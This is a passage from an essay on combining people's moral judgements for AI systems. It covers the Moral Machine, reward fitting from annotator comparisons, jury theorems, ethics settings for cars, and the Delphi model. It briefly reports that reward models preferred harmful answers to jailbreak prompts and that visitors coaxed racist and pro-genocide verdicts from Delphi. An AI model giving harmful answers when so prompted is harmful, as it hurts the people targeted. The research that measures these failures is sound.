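The theorem is correct, but it applies to the averaged model, which describes a population whose members all share the mean vector and differ only by random noise. Averaging the vectors removes real disagreement, such as when one group cares mostly about numbers and another mostly about age. The voting rules then give the same result because the differences that would have led them to different results have been removed.

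To check how much averaging changes the outcome, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the mean vector's choice with the result of a simulated Borda vote among the individual models on 3,000 test dilemmas. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. With two options, a Borda vote is a majority vote, so the mean vector went against the simulated majority in about 2% of those dilemmas. This is good evidence that averaging rarely changes the result on dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine, but it doesn't show that the individual models are accurate, because both sides of the comparison rely on them.

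There is some reason to doubt that each person's learned vector is accurate. Visitors made about 14 choices each, and with 23 weights to estimate, many different vectors will usually fit one person's answers perfectly. In simulations with 20 artificial voters whose true weights were known, Noothigattu and colleagues found that vectors learned from 30 choices per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time with ten features, but only 74.6% with twenty. They expect much of the error to cancel out over a million people, which is true of random errors but not of errors that most visitors share.

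Models predict a person's choices much better when that person gives more answers. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom compared up to 100 pairs. The models of these voters predicted roughly 90% of their choices. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) report in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that the project combined the preferences with a Borda count, and there is enough time before a food delivery for a few dozen models to vote.

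### When the average weights overrule the majority

The mean vector can lead to a different choice from the one the majority prefers. Suppose there are only two features, the number of lives saved and the youth of those saved. Two people have the weights (2, 0.5) and a third has (0, 3). One option saves one more life than the alternative but scores two units lower on youth, so the difference between them is (1, −2).

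For each of the first two people, the option scores 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = +1, so they approve. For the third it scores 0 × 1 − 3 × 2 = −6. The majority is in favour, two to one. The mean vector is (4/3, 4/3), which gives

4/3 × 1 − 4/3 × 2 = −4/3,

so the system rejects the option. Averaging the three scores directly gives the same number, (1 + 1 − 6) / 3 = −4/3. The mean vector therefore delivers a mean verdict, and it inherits the problem of people using different scales.

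The model assumes the same amount of random variation for everybody, so it can represent a very consistent person only by giving them large weights. A score of +1 means that the first two people would each choose the option 84% of the time, while a score of −6 means that the third would practically never choose it. The third person may care passionately about the young, but someone who clicked through the dilemmas quickly, always saving the younger group, would get the same extra influence. Rescaling every person's vector of weights to length 1 removes this advantage. Here it shrinks the margin from −1.33 to −0.34 but doesn't reverse the verdict.

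Feffer and colleagues point out that people in such a system are in effect voting on the weights rather than on the outcomes, and that only the direction of the mean vector matters. With a mean of (4/3, 4/3), one life is worth one unit of youth. The first two people would give up as many as four units of youth for a life, and the third wouldn't give up any, so the car would follow an exchange rate that none of the three accepts.

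Feffer and colleagues, whose main concern is how minorities fare under averaging, mention median-based rules as an alternative. Taking the median of each weight separately gives (2, 0.5), which results in approving the option. But this method doesn't always work. For example, if three people each care about a different one of three features, every median is zero and the car has no guidance.

### One score for divided annotators

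Chatbot developers usually skip the individual vectors and fit one score per response, called a reward, to everyone's pooled comparisons. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r is the reward. This is nearly the same curve as in the Moral Machine system. The important difference is that the aggregation now takes place inside the fitting procedure.

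Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, when annotators disagree, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count here is its average win rate, the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. In their June 2026 survey of social choice in AI alignment, Halpern and colleagues trace versions of this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

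The five people from the Borda example can serve as annotators. A beats each of the other responses 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 0.7. C's average is 0.2. These averages are the Borda points divided by ten. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these win rates gives rewards of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. These rewards imply that only 42% of people prefer A to B, but 60% do. The model has one score per response, so it can't reproduce all three win rates. Because B always beats C and A beats C only 60% of the time, the model places B much further above C than it places A, which puts B above A.

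Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the rewards predict an average win rate for each response that equals its actual average win rate. For A, the predictions are 42% against B and 78% against C, which average to the actual 60%. Since a response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average, sorting the responses by reward gives the same order as sorting them by actual average win rate.

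The result holds under idealised conditions. Developers must know the true win rate for every pair of responses, which would take unlimited data. They must also be able to set each response's score without changing the others. Finally, the responses that annotators compare must come at random from a single distribution, because the win rate is an average over that distribution.

The fit must also use the comparisons as people made them. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. With the same five annotators, A wins two, B one and C none, so this replacement puts A on top instead of B.

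Training can then make a model strongly favour a response that won only narrowly. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to its original probability times e^(k × reward), where k measures how strongly training favours high-reward responses. If A and B were equally likely at first and k is 10, B becomes about 21 times as likely as A, even though the Borda result was 7 to 6.

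### What comparisons leave out

A reward fitted to comparisons can also differ from the mean of people's values. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but the information is very valuable to the others. If 80% of users each lose 1 unit of value from seeing it and 20% each gain 20, the mean effect is −0.8 + 4 = +3.2, but 80% of comparisons favour the response that leaves the grant out.

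If the low-income students gained only 2 units each, the comparisons would be the same, but the mean effect would be −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by mean value. The two rankings do agree if people's departures from the mean are random noise that follows the same pattern for every response. That assumption may be reasonable for careless clicking, but not for the Pell Grant, where the effect depends on a student's income.

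They also ran an experiment on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested the fitted reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both halves. The annotators were following different instructions rather than different values, but fitting one model to the pooled data treats both the same way.

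They propose estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, and ranking responses by the bottom of the range. A response that some annotators would score very low then does badly even if others like it. In one version of the method, this lowered the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without making the model worse at judging helpfulness. The designer is still choosing an aggregation rule, in this case a cautious one that gives objectors a lot of power.

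### Where the research stands

Much of the work that Halpern and colleagues survey deals with cases where the conditions for the Borda result fail, or where no one wanted to use Borda.

One problem is near-duplicate responses. Each extra copy of C in the five-person example gives B five more points and A only three, so one extra copy widens B's lead from one point to three. Language models produce many paraphrases, so a response's reward can depend on how many versions of its rivals happened to be sampled. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, and proved that this makes the rewards stable. The developers must then decide which responses count as close.

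Another problem is that real reward models can't score each response independently, because they compute all scores from the same parameters. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give a simple example in which three responses have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, such as length. A reward that is a fixed multiple of that feature can put the longest response first or the shortest first, but never the middle one, even if every annotator likes it best. Ge and colleagues had already proved that standard fitting can rank two responses against the unanimous view of the annotators. Nasipuri and colleagues propose a fitting method that penalises such violations directly. On a real dataset, it reduced violations of majority and unanimous preferences by a modest 16% compared with the standard fit.

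Other researchers don't use a single score. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses whose random draws annotators would prefer at least half the time over random draws from any other mix. If one response beats each of the others by majority, the mix is that response alone, so the five annotators would get A. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues on how much mean value a method can lose in the worst case. When annotators fairly reliably choose what they value more, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons has a better worst case than Nash learning, and the standard fit's worst case is at least about twice as bad.

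Asking each person for slightly more information may help more than using a more sophisticated rule to combine their answers. With one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two responses can't be distinguished from one that is bitterly split. Two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell them apart under fairly mild assumptions. The time people take to answer also gives some indication of how strongly they feel.

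Some of the newest methods fit several rewards for different groups, or one for each user, instead of producing one position. A chatbot can then present several answers or the one that suits the person asking. Halpern and colleagues mention the worry that personal rewards will reinforce what each user already thinks. Keeping several positions is hardly an option for a self-driving car, since the people in its path may belong to different groups and the car can steer only one way.

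## Why should a machine follow the majority or the average?

A car can steer only one way, so it can't follow everyone's moral views. It could follow the manufacturer's, a philosopher's or the owner's, so anyone who favours a moral average has to explain why it should follow the public's. Baum finds three justifications. The procedural one is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so designers shouldn't impose their own ethics. The abstention justification is that designers may prefer to leave ethics to society, and the wise-crowd justification is that many people together may judge better than one.

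### A say for everyone affected

A self-driving car endangers pedestrians who never agreed to its rules, and the engineers who wrote those rules have no special right to decide whom it should hit. Baum compares this procedural argument to the American slogan "no taxation without representation", and cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for the view that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. The argument applies even if an engineer has better moral judgement than the public, because the pedestrians could still complain that nobody had asked them.

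This seems right but incomplete, and Baum accepts a weakened version of it. Designers who ask the public must still choose how to combine the answers, and fairness between people doesn't determine that choice. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank the options A, B and C. C wins under the Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again. B wins under ranked pairs, a rule based on head-to-head majorities. All three rules give every voter an equal say, but the designer's choice of rule decides the outcome.

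People can also have a reason to exaggerate when their judgements affect the result. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6 and the third honestly thinks it deserves a 3, so the mean is 5. If the third person reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to what they wanted. Exaggerating doesn't change the median, which is 6 either way. Casual visitors to a survey website have little to gain by exaggerating, but a taxi company or a cycling association would have a strong incentive to do so if the answers decided how cars drive.

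The abstention argument is strongest as an argument from humility. Few engineers have studied ethics, and every moral theory so far faces serious objections, so an engineer who picks one has a good chance of picking badly. Engineers still have to think about ethics when they decide whose judgements count, how to measure them and how to combine them, but that doesn't refute the more modest claim that someone who distrusts their own judgement should ask other people.

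### The Condorcet jury theorem

Baum leaves open whether crowds really are wise. The best-known reason for thinking so is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out for a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. It has three assumptions:

- One of the options is correct, whatever the group decides.
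- Each person has the same probability p of voting for the correct option, and p is above one half.
- People's errors are statistically independent, so learning that one person is wrong tells you nothing about whether the others are.

The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. (The size has to be odd, to avoid ties.) For n people it is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

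where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, only slightly more often than a single judge.

With 101 such judges, about 61 will be right on average. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average and happens roughly 2% of the time. The table shows how quickly the effect grows. The figures for 51% and 60% come from List and Goodin's *Epistemic Democracy* (2001), and those for 40% follow by symmetry.

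| Number of judges | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 52.7% | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 58.0% | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| 1,001 | 73.7% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

The last column shows that if people are wrong more often than right, a majority vote is wrong even more often than a single person, and asking more people makes the result worse.

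List and Goodin note that people don't need to be equally good judges if their average probability of being right is above one half. They also prove a version for more than two options, where the option with the most votes wins. Each person then only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. If there are five options, and each person chooses the correct one 35% of the time and the others 20%, 15%, 15% and 15% of the time, the correct option comes first about 97% of the time in a group of 101, although each member is usually wrong. This version would be useful for a car with several possible manoeuvres.

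### Errors that people share

The assumption that people's errors are independent is harder to defend. Their errors can be correlated even if they never talk to each other, because they rely on the same evidence, concepts and language. Survey respondents also answer the same questionnaire, so if the lack of a third option pushes one person towards sparing the young, it will push many others the same way.

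Suppose that three quarters of moral questions are straightforward, and each person gets those right 70% of the time. The rest are misleading, and each person gets those right only 30% of the time. Overall, each person is right

0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6

of the time, just like the judges in the table. But a group of 101 will get nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its majority is right about 75% of the time instead of 98%. A group of a million would also be right 75% of the time.

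According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, larger groups are still more reliable if shared circumstances are helpful at least as often as they are misleading to the same degree. As groups grow, their reliability approaches the probability that the circumstances are helpful plus half the probability that they are neutral, rather than certainty. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, concludes that crowds are not infallible but can still do better than individuals. In the example, 75% is a real improvement on 60%, but a few dozen people are enough to get most of it, so the Moral Machine's size is a weak reason to trust its verdicts.

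### Can a majority be right about morality?

The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, and some critics deny that moral and political questions do. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this depends partly on the question. Whether British voters prefer to stay in the European Union is a question about what they want, but whether membership is better for the country sounds more like a question of fact. Similarly, "Which car would you buy?" is only about what the buyer wants, while "Which car acts rightly?" may have a correct answer.

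Someone can accept this without believing that moral facts exist independently of human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, facts that a society has constructed would be enough, as long as they were in place before the vote. But the right answer can't be defined as whatever the majority chooses, because the majority would then be right merely by definition.

The usual method of training chatbots also treats disagreement between annotators as noise around one right score. Halpern and colleagues say that it has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. The jury theorem is also most plausible for these tasks, because the remaining disagreement may well be slips. Conitzer and colleagues mostly limit their claim of greater accuracy to questions of truthfulness.

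Even if moral questions have correct answers, it is hard to tell whether people are better than chance at finding them. We can't tell from the vote itself, because a large crowd would split 60 to 40 whether each person were right 60% of the time or only 40%. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention an argument that systematic error is unstable, because anyone who noticed that they were usually wrong could reverse their judgements. A weather forecaster could do this, because the next day's weather shows whether the forecast was right. Moral judgements get no such check, and errors can last, as when whole societies accepted slavery for centuries.

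The problem is worse in contested cases. Eastern and Southern majorities may disagree, for example, about whether to save a child crossing on red or an old man crossing on green. If there is one right answer for everyone, one of these majorities is wrong, however large it is. If the right answer depends on the society, both may be right, but a worldwide average would be a mistake.

Baum also objects that the wise-crowd argument needs a standard for calling the crowd's judgements "better". The standard can't be the crowd's own views, because then the average view would be best according to the average view, which is circular. It has to come from some independent moral view, which the procedural argument was meant to avoid. List and Goodin describe the same split among theorists of democracy. Epistemic democrats value voting because it tends to reach the right answer, while pure procedural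 democrats think there is no right answer apart from what a fair procedure produces.

The conflict is real, but Baum may overstate it. The jury theorem requires an independent standard to exist, but the designer need not know what it is, and it is reasonable to want decisions to be both fair and correct. The two aims conflict when some people are better judges than others. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that the most accurate rule then weights people's votes by competence, with a negative weight for anyone who is wrong more often than right. A negative weight counts a person's vote against the option they chose, which makes sense if only accuracy matters but hardly gives that person a say.

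### The tyranny of the unusual few

A designer who doesn't trust the public could use a moral theory instead. Savulescu and colleagues object that no theory is generally accepted, and that the main ones conflict in the very cases where a machine would need them. Their example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Utilitarians think we must divert it. Some deontologists, who believe that certain acts are wrong even when they have the best results, think we must not. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, which gives each of the six people a 50% chance of surviving. A policymaker who defers to "the experts" can therefore choose one who already shares the policymaker's view.

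Moral theories also rest partly on intuitions about cases, in practice those of a small number of philosophers. Savulescu and colleagues point out that philosophers may have unusual backgrounds and personalities, and that the wording of a question can sway them as it sways everyone else. We therefore risk "the tyranny of the unusual few". Baum's extreme example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum suspects that Benatar's views were better before he reflected on them.

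If philosophers' intuitions count as evidence, we need a reason to ignore everyone else's. Savulescu and colleagues think that an intuition gains support when people in many cultures share it, unless there are grounds for suspecting bias. This is a good argument for consulting surveys, but a much weaker one for following them. Members of the public disagree with each other, as philosophers do, and averaging their answers doesn't show who is right. A philosopher who reaches a strange conclusion has at least published the reasoning, so others can look for the mistake, whereas an average judgement comes without reasons. Savulescu and colleagues themselves want survey results to be one input to policy, alongside ethical theories.

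### Democratic legitimacy

The public might also deserve influence because it lives under the resulting policy. Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a liberal democracy, a policy is legitimate only if the public has had a role in shaping it. This role can be indirect, so an unpopular law can still be legitimate if elected representatives passed it. But while people are still discussing which policy to adopt, public support for an option is a pro tanto reason to choose it, meaning a reason that others can outweigh.

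A carmaker that programs a poll result into its cars has measured public opinion, but nobody has authorised it to act on that opinion. Members of a parliament are elected, have to debate a law in public and face the voters again, and a court may review what they did. The legitimacy argument is therefore a better reason for showing survey results to lawmakers than for building them directly into cars.

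Conitzer and colleagues make the more practical argument that chatbot developers already combine people's conflicting judgements, so they could use social choice theory to do it deliberately. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to make AI systems fairer, more accurate and more widely accepted.

One proposal is to have a jury of several people rank the possible responses to each prompt, then merge the rankings with an explicit rule before training. Another is to train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, then use it to simulate a vote by a representative sample of the population.

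The case for making the rule explicit is strong, because other people can then see and criticise it. The expected benefits are less certain, because Conitzer and colleagues support them with reasons rather than experimental evidence and say that much more research is needed. The simulated vote also fits awkwardly with giving people a say, since most of the people it represents would never have been asked.

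### One setting for everyone or one for each owner?

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups who disagree about AI could sometimes each have their own system. For cars, the extreme version is an individual ethics setting, which lets each owner decide what the car does in an emergency. This avoids averaging, but pedestrians in the car's path have no control over the setting, and the owners may end up worse off too.

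The evidence, including the buying figures that Savulescu and colleagues cite, comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which reports six online surveys in the United States with 182 to 451 participants each. The 76% who favoured saving the most lives were choosing between saving one passenger and saving ten pedestrians. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

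The table shows the reluctance to buy such a car alongside other median answers from the surveys, all on scales that run up to 100.

| Question | Median |
|---|---|
| Most moral programming (0 = always protect the passenger, 100 = minimise deaths) | 85 |
| Likelihood of buying a car that protects its passengers | 50 |
| Likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to minimise deaths | 19 |
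| Likelihood of buying a self-driving car without regulation | 59 |
| Likelihood of buying one if the law made it minimise deaths | 21 |

In another of the surveys, people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. They gave the program that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program for a car they would buy themselves.

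Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone is tempted to act in a way that leaves the group worse off. In a simple model, everyone in a large town drives alone and also walks. Each car has the same tiny chance q per year of an emergency in which it must kill either its driver or ten pedestrians. If all cars minimise deaths, each resident's yearly risk of being killed this way is q, all of it from driving. If all cars protect their drivers, the risk is 10q, all of it from walking.

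If owners can choose their car's setting, one who switches to the protective setting removes their own risk as a driver, while the extra deaths fall almost entirely on other people. If everyone else's car minimises deaths, switching cuts the owner's risk from q to almost zero. If everyone else's car is protective, switching cuts it from 11q to 10q. Self-interested owners will therefore all switch, and each will face ten times the risk they would have faced if every car minimised deaths.

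Savulescu and colleagues add that owners who could choose in more detail might program their cars to save people like themselves, or their own families. They conclude that the market should not decide, and that governments may have to give people incentives to use the more ethical car, or even force them to.

However, a law could backfire. Participants' average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice of passengers was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars could prevent up to 90% of accidents, whereas a choice between a passenger and ten pedestrians will be very rare. If the law puts off as many buyers as the drop from 59 to 21 suggests, the delay in adopting the cars could cause more deaths than the better programming prevents.

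That drop may not predict what people would do. The participants received 25 cents each to answer questions about a product they couldn't yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinion on such a new issue may change. The survey also compared no regulation with a law that might sacrifice the buyer, so it can't show how people would react to a different rule, such as one requiring every car to brake in its lane.

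The results also show how hard it can be to follow public opinion. Most people judged that a car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, but on average people opposed a law that would require it. A government that wants to do what the public thinks right would have to choose between these judgements. The dilemma is a good reason for having a shared setting, but not for choosing that setting by survey, because the owners would escape the dilemma just as well if a parliament chose it.

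*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics setting, whether personal or mandatory. But a car without one will still do something when it can't avoid a collision. If all cars are built to do the same thing, their owners and everyone else on the road will live with a shared rule anyway.

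## What if the majority is wrong?

The main philosophical objection to averaging people's moral judgements is that a rule can be democratic and still be wrong, because even widespread approval doesn't make an act right. A machine that follows public opinion could therefore do something terrible that the public approves of.

### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality slide from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Applied to surveys, the complaint becomes an argument:

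1. A survey result is a statement about what is the case, such as "most people judge that the car should spare the child".
2. No statement about what ought to be done follows from statements about what is the case alone.
3. So "the car ought to spare the child" doesn't follow from the survey alone.

Some philosophers dispute the second premise, but defenders of surveys can accept the whole argument and add a premise that links the two. History counts most against the premise that majorities are right by definition, but it also weakens the claim that they are probably right. The claim that a shared machine ought to follow the majority can hold even if the majority is often wrong, since someone who thinks the voters are mistaken may still think that the law should follow them.

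### What earlier majorities approved of

Savulescu and colleagues point out that until fairly recently, very many people believed that women should be subordinate to men and that white people were superior. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) gives two more examples, the acceptance of slavery in the nineteenth-century United States and of homophobia in the twentieth century.

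If majority approval made acts right, slavery would have been right wherever most people supported it, and would have become wrong once support fell below half. Because "wrong" would have meant "unpopular", the first abolitionists would have been mistaken by definition and could not even have argued that the majority was wrong.

Relativists, who hold that moral truth depends on the beliefs or practices of a group, may accept something like this. Paulo and colleagues note that it is easier to give public opinion a role under relativism than under the view that one morality applies to everyone. But relativists still have to explain why a poll, rather than a society's traditions or institutions, settles what that society's morality is.

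These were partly errors of standing, meaning whose views are counted, since nobody asked the enslaved. But counting everyone would not have been enough, because a free majority could still have outvoted an enslaved minority, and some women in both Britain and the United States organised against giving women the vote.

Some examples are current. Talat and colleagues cite evidence that majorities in parts of Europe hold prejudiced views about Roma people. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that later generations may also see our preference for humans over animals as a prejudice. That preference was the strongest in the Moral Machine data, so the size of a majority does not help us identify the errors of our own time.

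### John Harris's attack on the Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues said that ethicists' advice would be "useless" if it strayed too far from what the public would accept. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), the British philosopher John Harris called the experiment itself "useless". Paulo and colleagues report that he compared it to settling "whether the world is flat by finding out what people would prefer".

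Harris is right that the Earth would be round whatever a survey found, but the comparison is only half fair. A survey about the Earth's shape would ask what people believe, while the Moral Machine's questions can be read as asking either what people believe or what they would like to be true. People's beliefs about the Earth are also decent evidence of its shape if they have had some contact with the facts.

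Harris also objected that public morality develops slowly, through history, literature and personal experience, whereas the website collected snap answers "as if playing a computer game". A slower survey that gave people information and time to think would partly address this complaint about measurement, but not the flat-Earth objection that a majority can be wrong.

Harris's other objections are legal. In an English case of 1884, shipwrecked sailors were charged with murder after killing and eating their cabin boy to survive. Harris concludes that designers can't simply assume a car may kill an innocent person out of necessity. In another case, surgeons in Manchester could save the stronger of two conjoined twins only by an operation that would kill the weaker one, and the operation was permitted only after a long legal process. Harris thinks a mature democracy makes such decisions through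 that kind of process.

Paulo and colleagues answer that democracies can change their laws, and may consult public preferences when they do. They add that calling a preference immoral because it conflicts with the law is circular, since one could equally say that the law should change because it conflicts with people's morality. A rule for cars also differs from a decision in a lifeboat, because legislators can debate it in advance. These are good replies, but they defend using a survey to inform legislators, which is a weaker proposal than the one Harris attacked. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the experiment's designers, has said that it was meant to let citizens voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed, and never to decide by poll what cars ought to do.

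### Delphi, a model of crowd morality

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a model called Delphi online, which gave a moral verdict on any situation a visitor typed in. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they built it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. They compiled 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from existing datasets, including reworded versions of the same judgement. The judgements came from crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The researchers then trained a language model to predict these judgements. Delphi's verdict was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

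To test Delphi, Jiang and colleagues asked three crowdworkers whether each of its answers was plausible, and took the majority's view. The majority found 92.8% of Delphi's answers plausible, compared with 82.8% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model of the period, after it had seen 30 examples. The score measures agreement with a crowd, so if someone had run the same project among the free citizens of an eighteenth-century slave colony, a model that approved of slavery could have scored just as well.

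Visitors soon coaxed racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers out of the website, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and later a form with three boxes to tick. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi labelled genocide "okay" if it creates jobs. The crowdworkers are unlikely to have thought so, so this looks like a failure to learn their morality. A better model could fix that, but it would also reproduce the crowd's real prejudices more faithfully.

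Jiang and colleagues looked for such prejudices by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of them, or about 105. The rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.19%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have been about whether poor people do enjoy these rights rather than whether they should, which is Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought".

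### The tyranny of the mean

Talat and colleagues published their critique within weeks of Delphi's release. One section, "The Tyranny of the Mean", starts from a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the mean guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because moral questions have no single, checkable answer like the ox's weight. A model that turns average opinion into verdicts in effect treats the average as correct.

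They probably overstate this. In the same section they call discrimination against Roma people unethical even where most people favour it. This suggests that some moral questions do have right answers that a majority can miss, even though we have no instrument for measuring them.

Their other argument applies whether or not moral truths exist. Societies change their moral views through debate, and slavery ended partly because people could dispute the accepted view. A model trained on existing judgements relies on the majority view but gives nobody a chance to argue with it, which they call "populism without democracy". Such a model also makes it unclear who is responsible for its judgements. A crowdworker can defend or withdraw a judgement, but when a model combines thousands of judgements, no single person holds the resulting view.

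In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi is descriptive, and that its outputs can be read like the results of the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. But the survey reports what share of people in a country hold a view, whereas Delphi's output was simply "it's wrong". An output such as "81% of American crowdworkers would call this wrong" would have fitted the defence much better.

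Talat and colleagues also objected that a model can't build a coherent ethics out of conflicting judgements. Jiang and colleagues answered that moral philosophers and scientists both start from inconsistent material and work towards consistency. This is a fair point about ethics in general, but Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in the way philosophers have in mind.

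Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) concede more in the later published version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They describe the crowdworkers as mainly educated, white Americans, and accept that a model built only on crowd judgements will be vulnerable to the crowd's shared prejudices. They also report two attempts to correct the model.

The researchers took 78,131 queries from Delphi's public website, many about race, gender or religion, and paid crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers. Training on the corrections cut the failure rate on the human-rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. The judgements still came from a crowd, but the researchers chose which queries it judged.

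The other attempt added explicit rules. The system breaks a situation into parts, rewords it several ways and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It also applies ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It then marks which verdicts contradict each other and searches for the overall judgement that leaves the least conflict. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally extreme queries that users had written to trick the model, and fell by 2.0% on the ordinary test questions. Some loss is to be expected, because the rules can only make a difference by sometimes overriding the crowd's verdict.

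Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi isn't ready to be an authority on everyday ethical decisions. In the earlier paper, they conceded that testing a model against the Universal Declaration excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. Hardly anyone will object to excluding those opinions, but it means that some moral judgements aren't counted.

### Which preferences should be left out?

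Philosophers faced this problem long before Delphi, because utilitarians who want to satisfy as many preferences as possible must decide what to do about vicious ones. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire swimmers. Each swimmer then benefits from an admirer's preference as well as their own, which Dworkin regarded as double counting. Likewise, a despised group gets less because others think it deserves less. Leaving out external preferences is meant to protect the principle that each person counts for one.

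Applied strictly, Dworkin's filter would remove every answer in the Moral Machine's database, because visitors were never in the dilemmas themselves and were always deciding what should happen to other people. But Dworkin was objecting to adding up preferences when each one counts as a claim to have something. If the answers are treated as evidence about what is right, they aren't claims, and his double-counting argument doesn't apply directly. Whether a survey needs the filter therefore depends on why its designers are adding up the answers.

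The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that is the usual technical argument for adding up people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain how AI researchers use it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Suppose that every person and the machine obey the standard axioms of rational choice and share the same beliefs, and that the machine must prefer any option that everyone prefers. The machine then has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, which are numbers for how much they value each outcome.

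Harsanyi wanted to leave out antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. He reasoned that we care about satisfying other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. Excluding these preferences requires knowing people's motives, which surveys rarely record. Someone who spares an executive instead of a homeless man may despise the homeless, or may believe that more people depend on the executive.

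Robert Goodin, a political theorist, argued in "Laundering Preferences" (1986) that people may themselves have reasons to want some of their preferences ignored. A smoker, for example, can crave a cigarette and wish they didn't. The Moral Machine's slider answers may show something similar, since visitors who had favoured executives in the dilemmas mostly chose equality when they gave their views on status directly. A designer who follows the slider answers is using the visitors' own correction. But this kind of laundering works best on people who already partly agree that the preference should be ignored, and a convinced racist has no such second thoughts.

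### Does the filter need an ethical theory?

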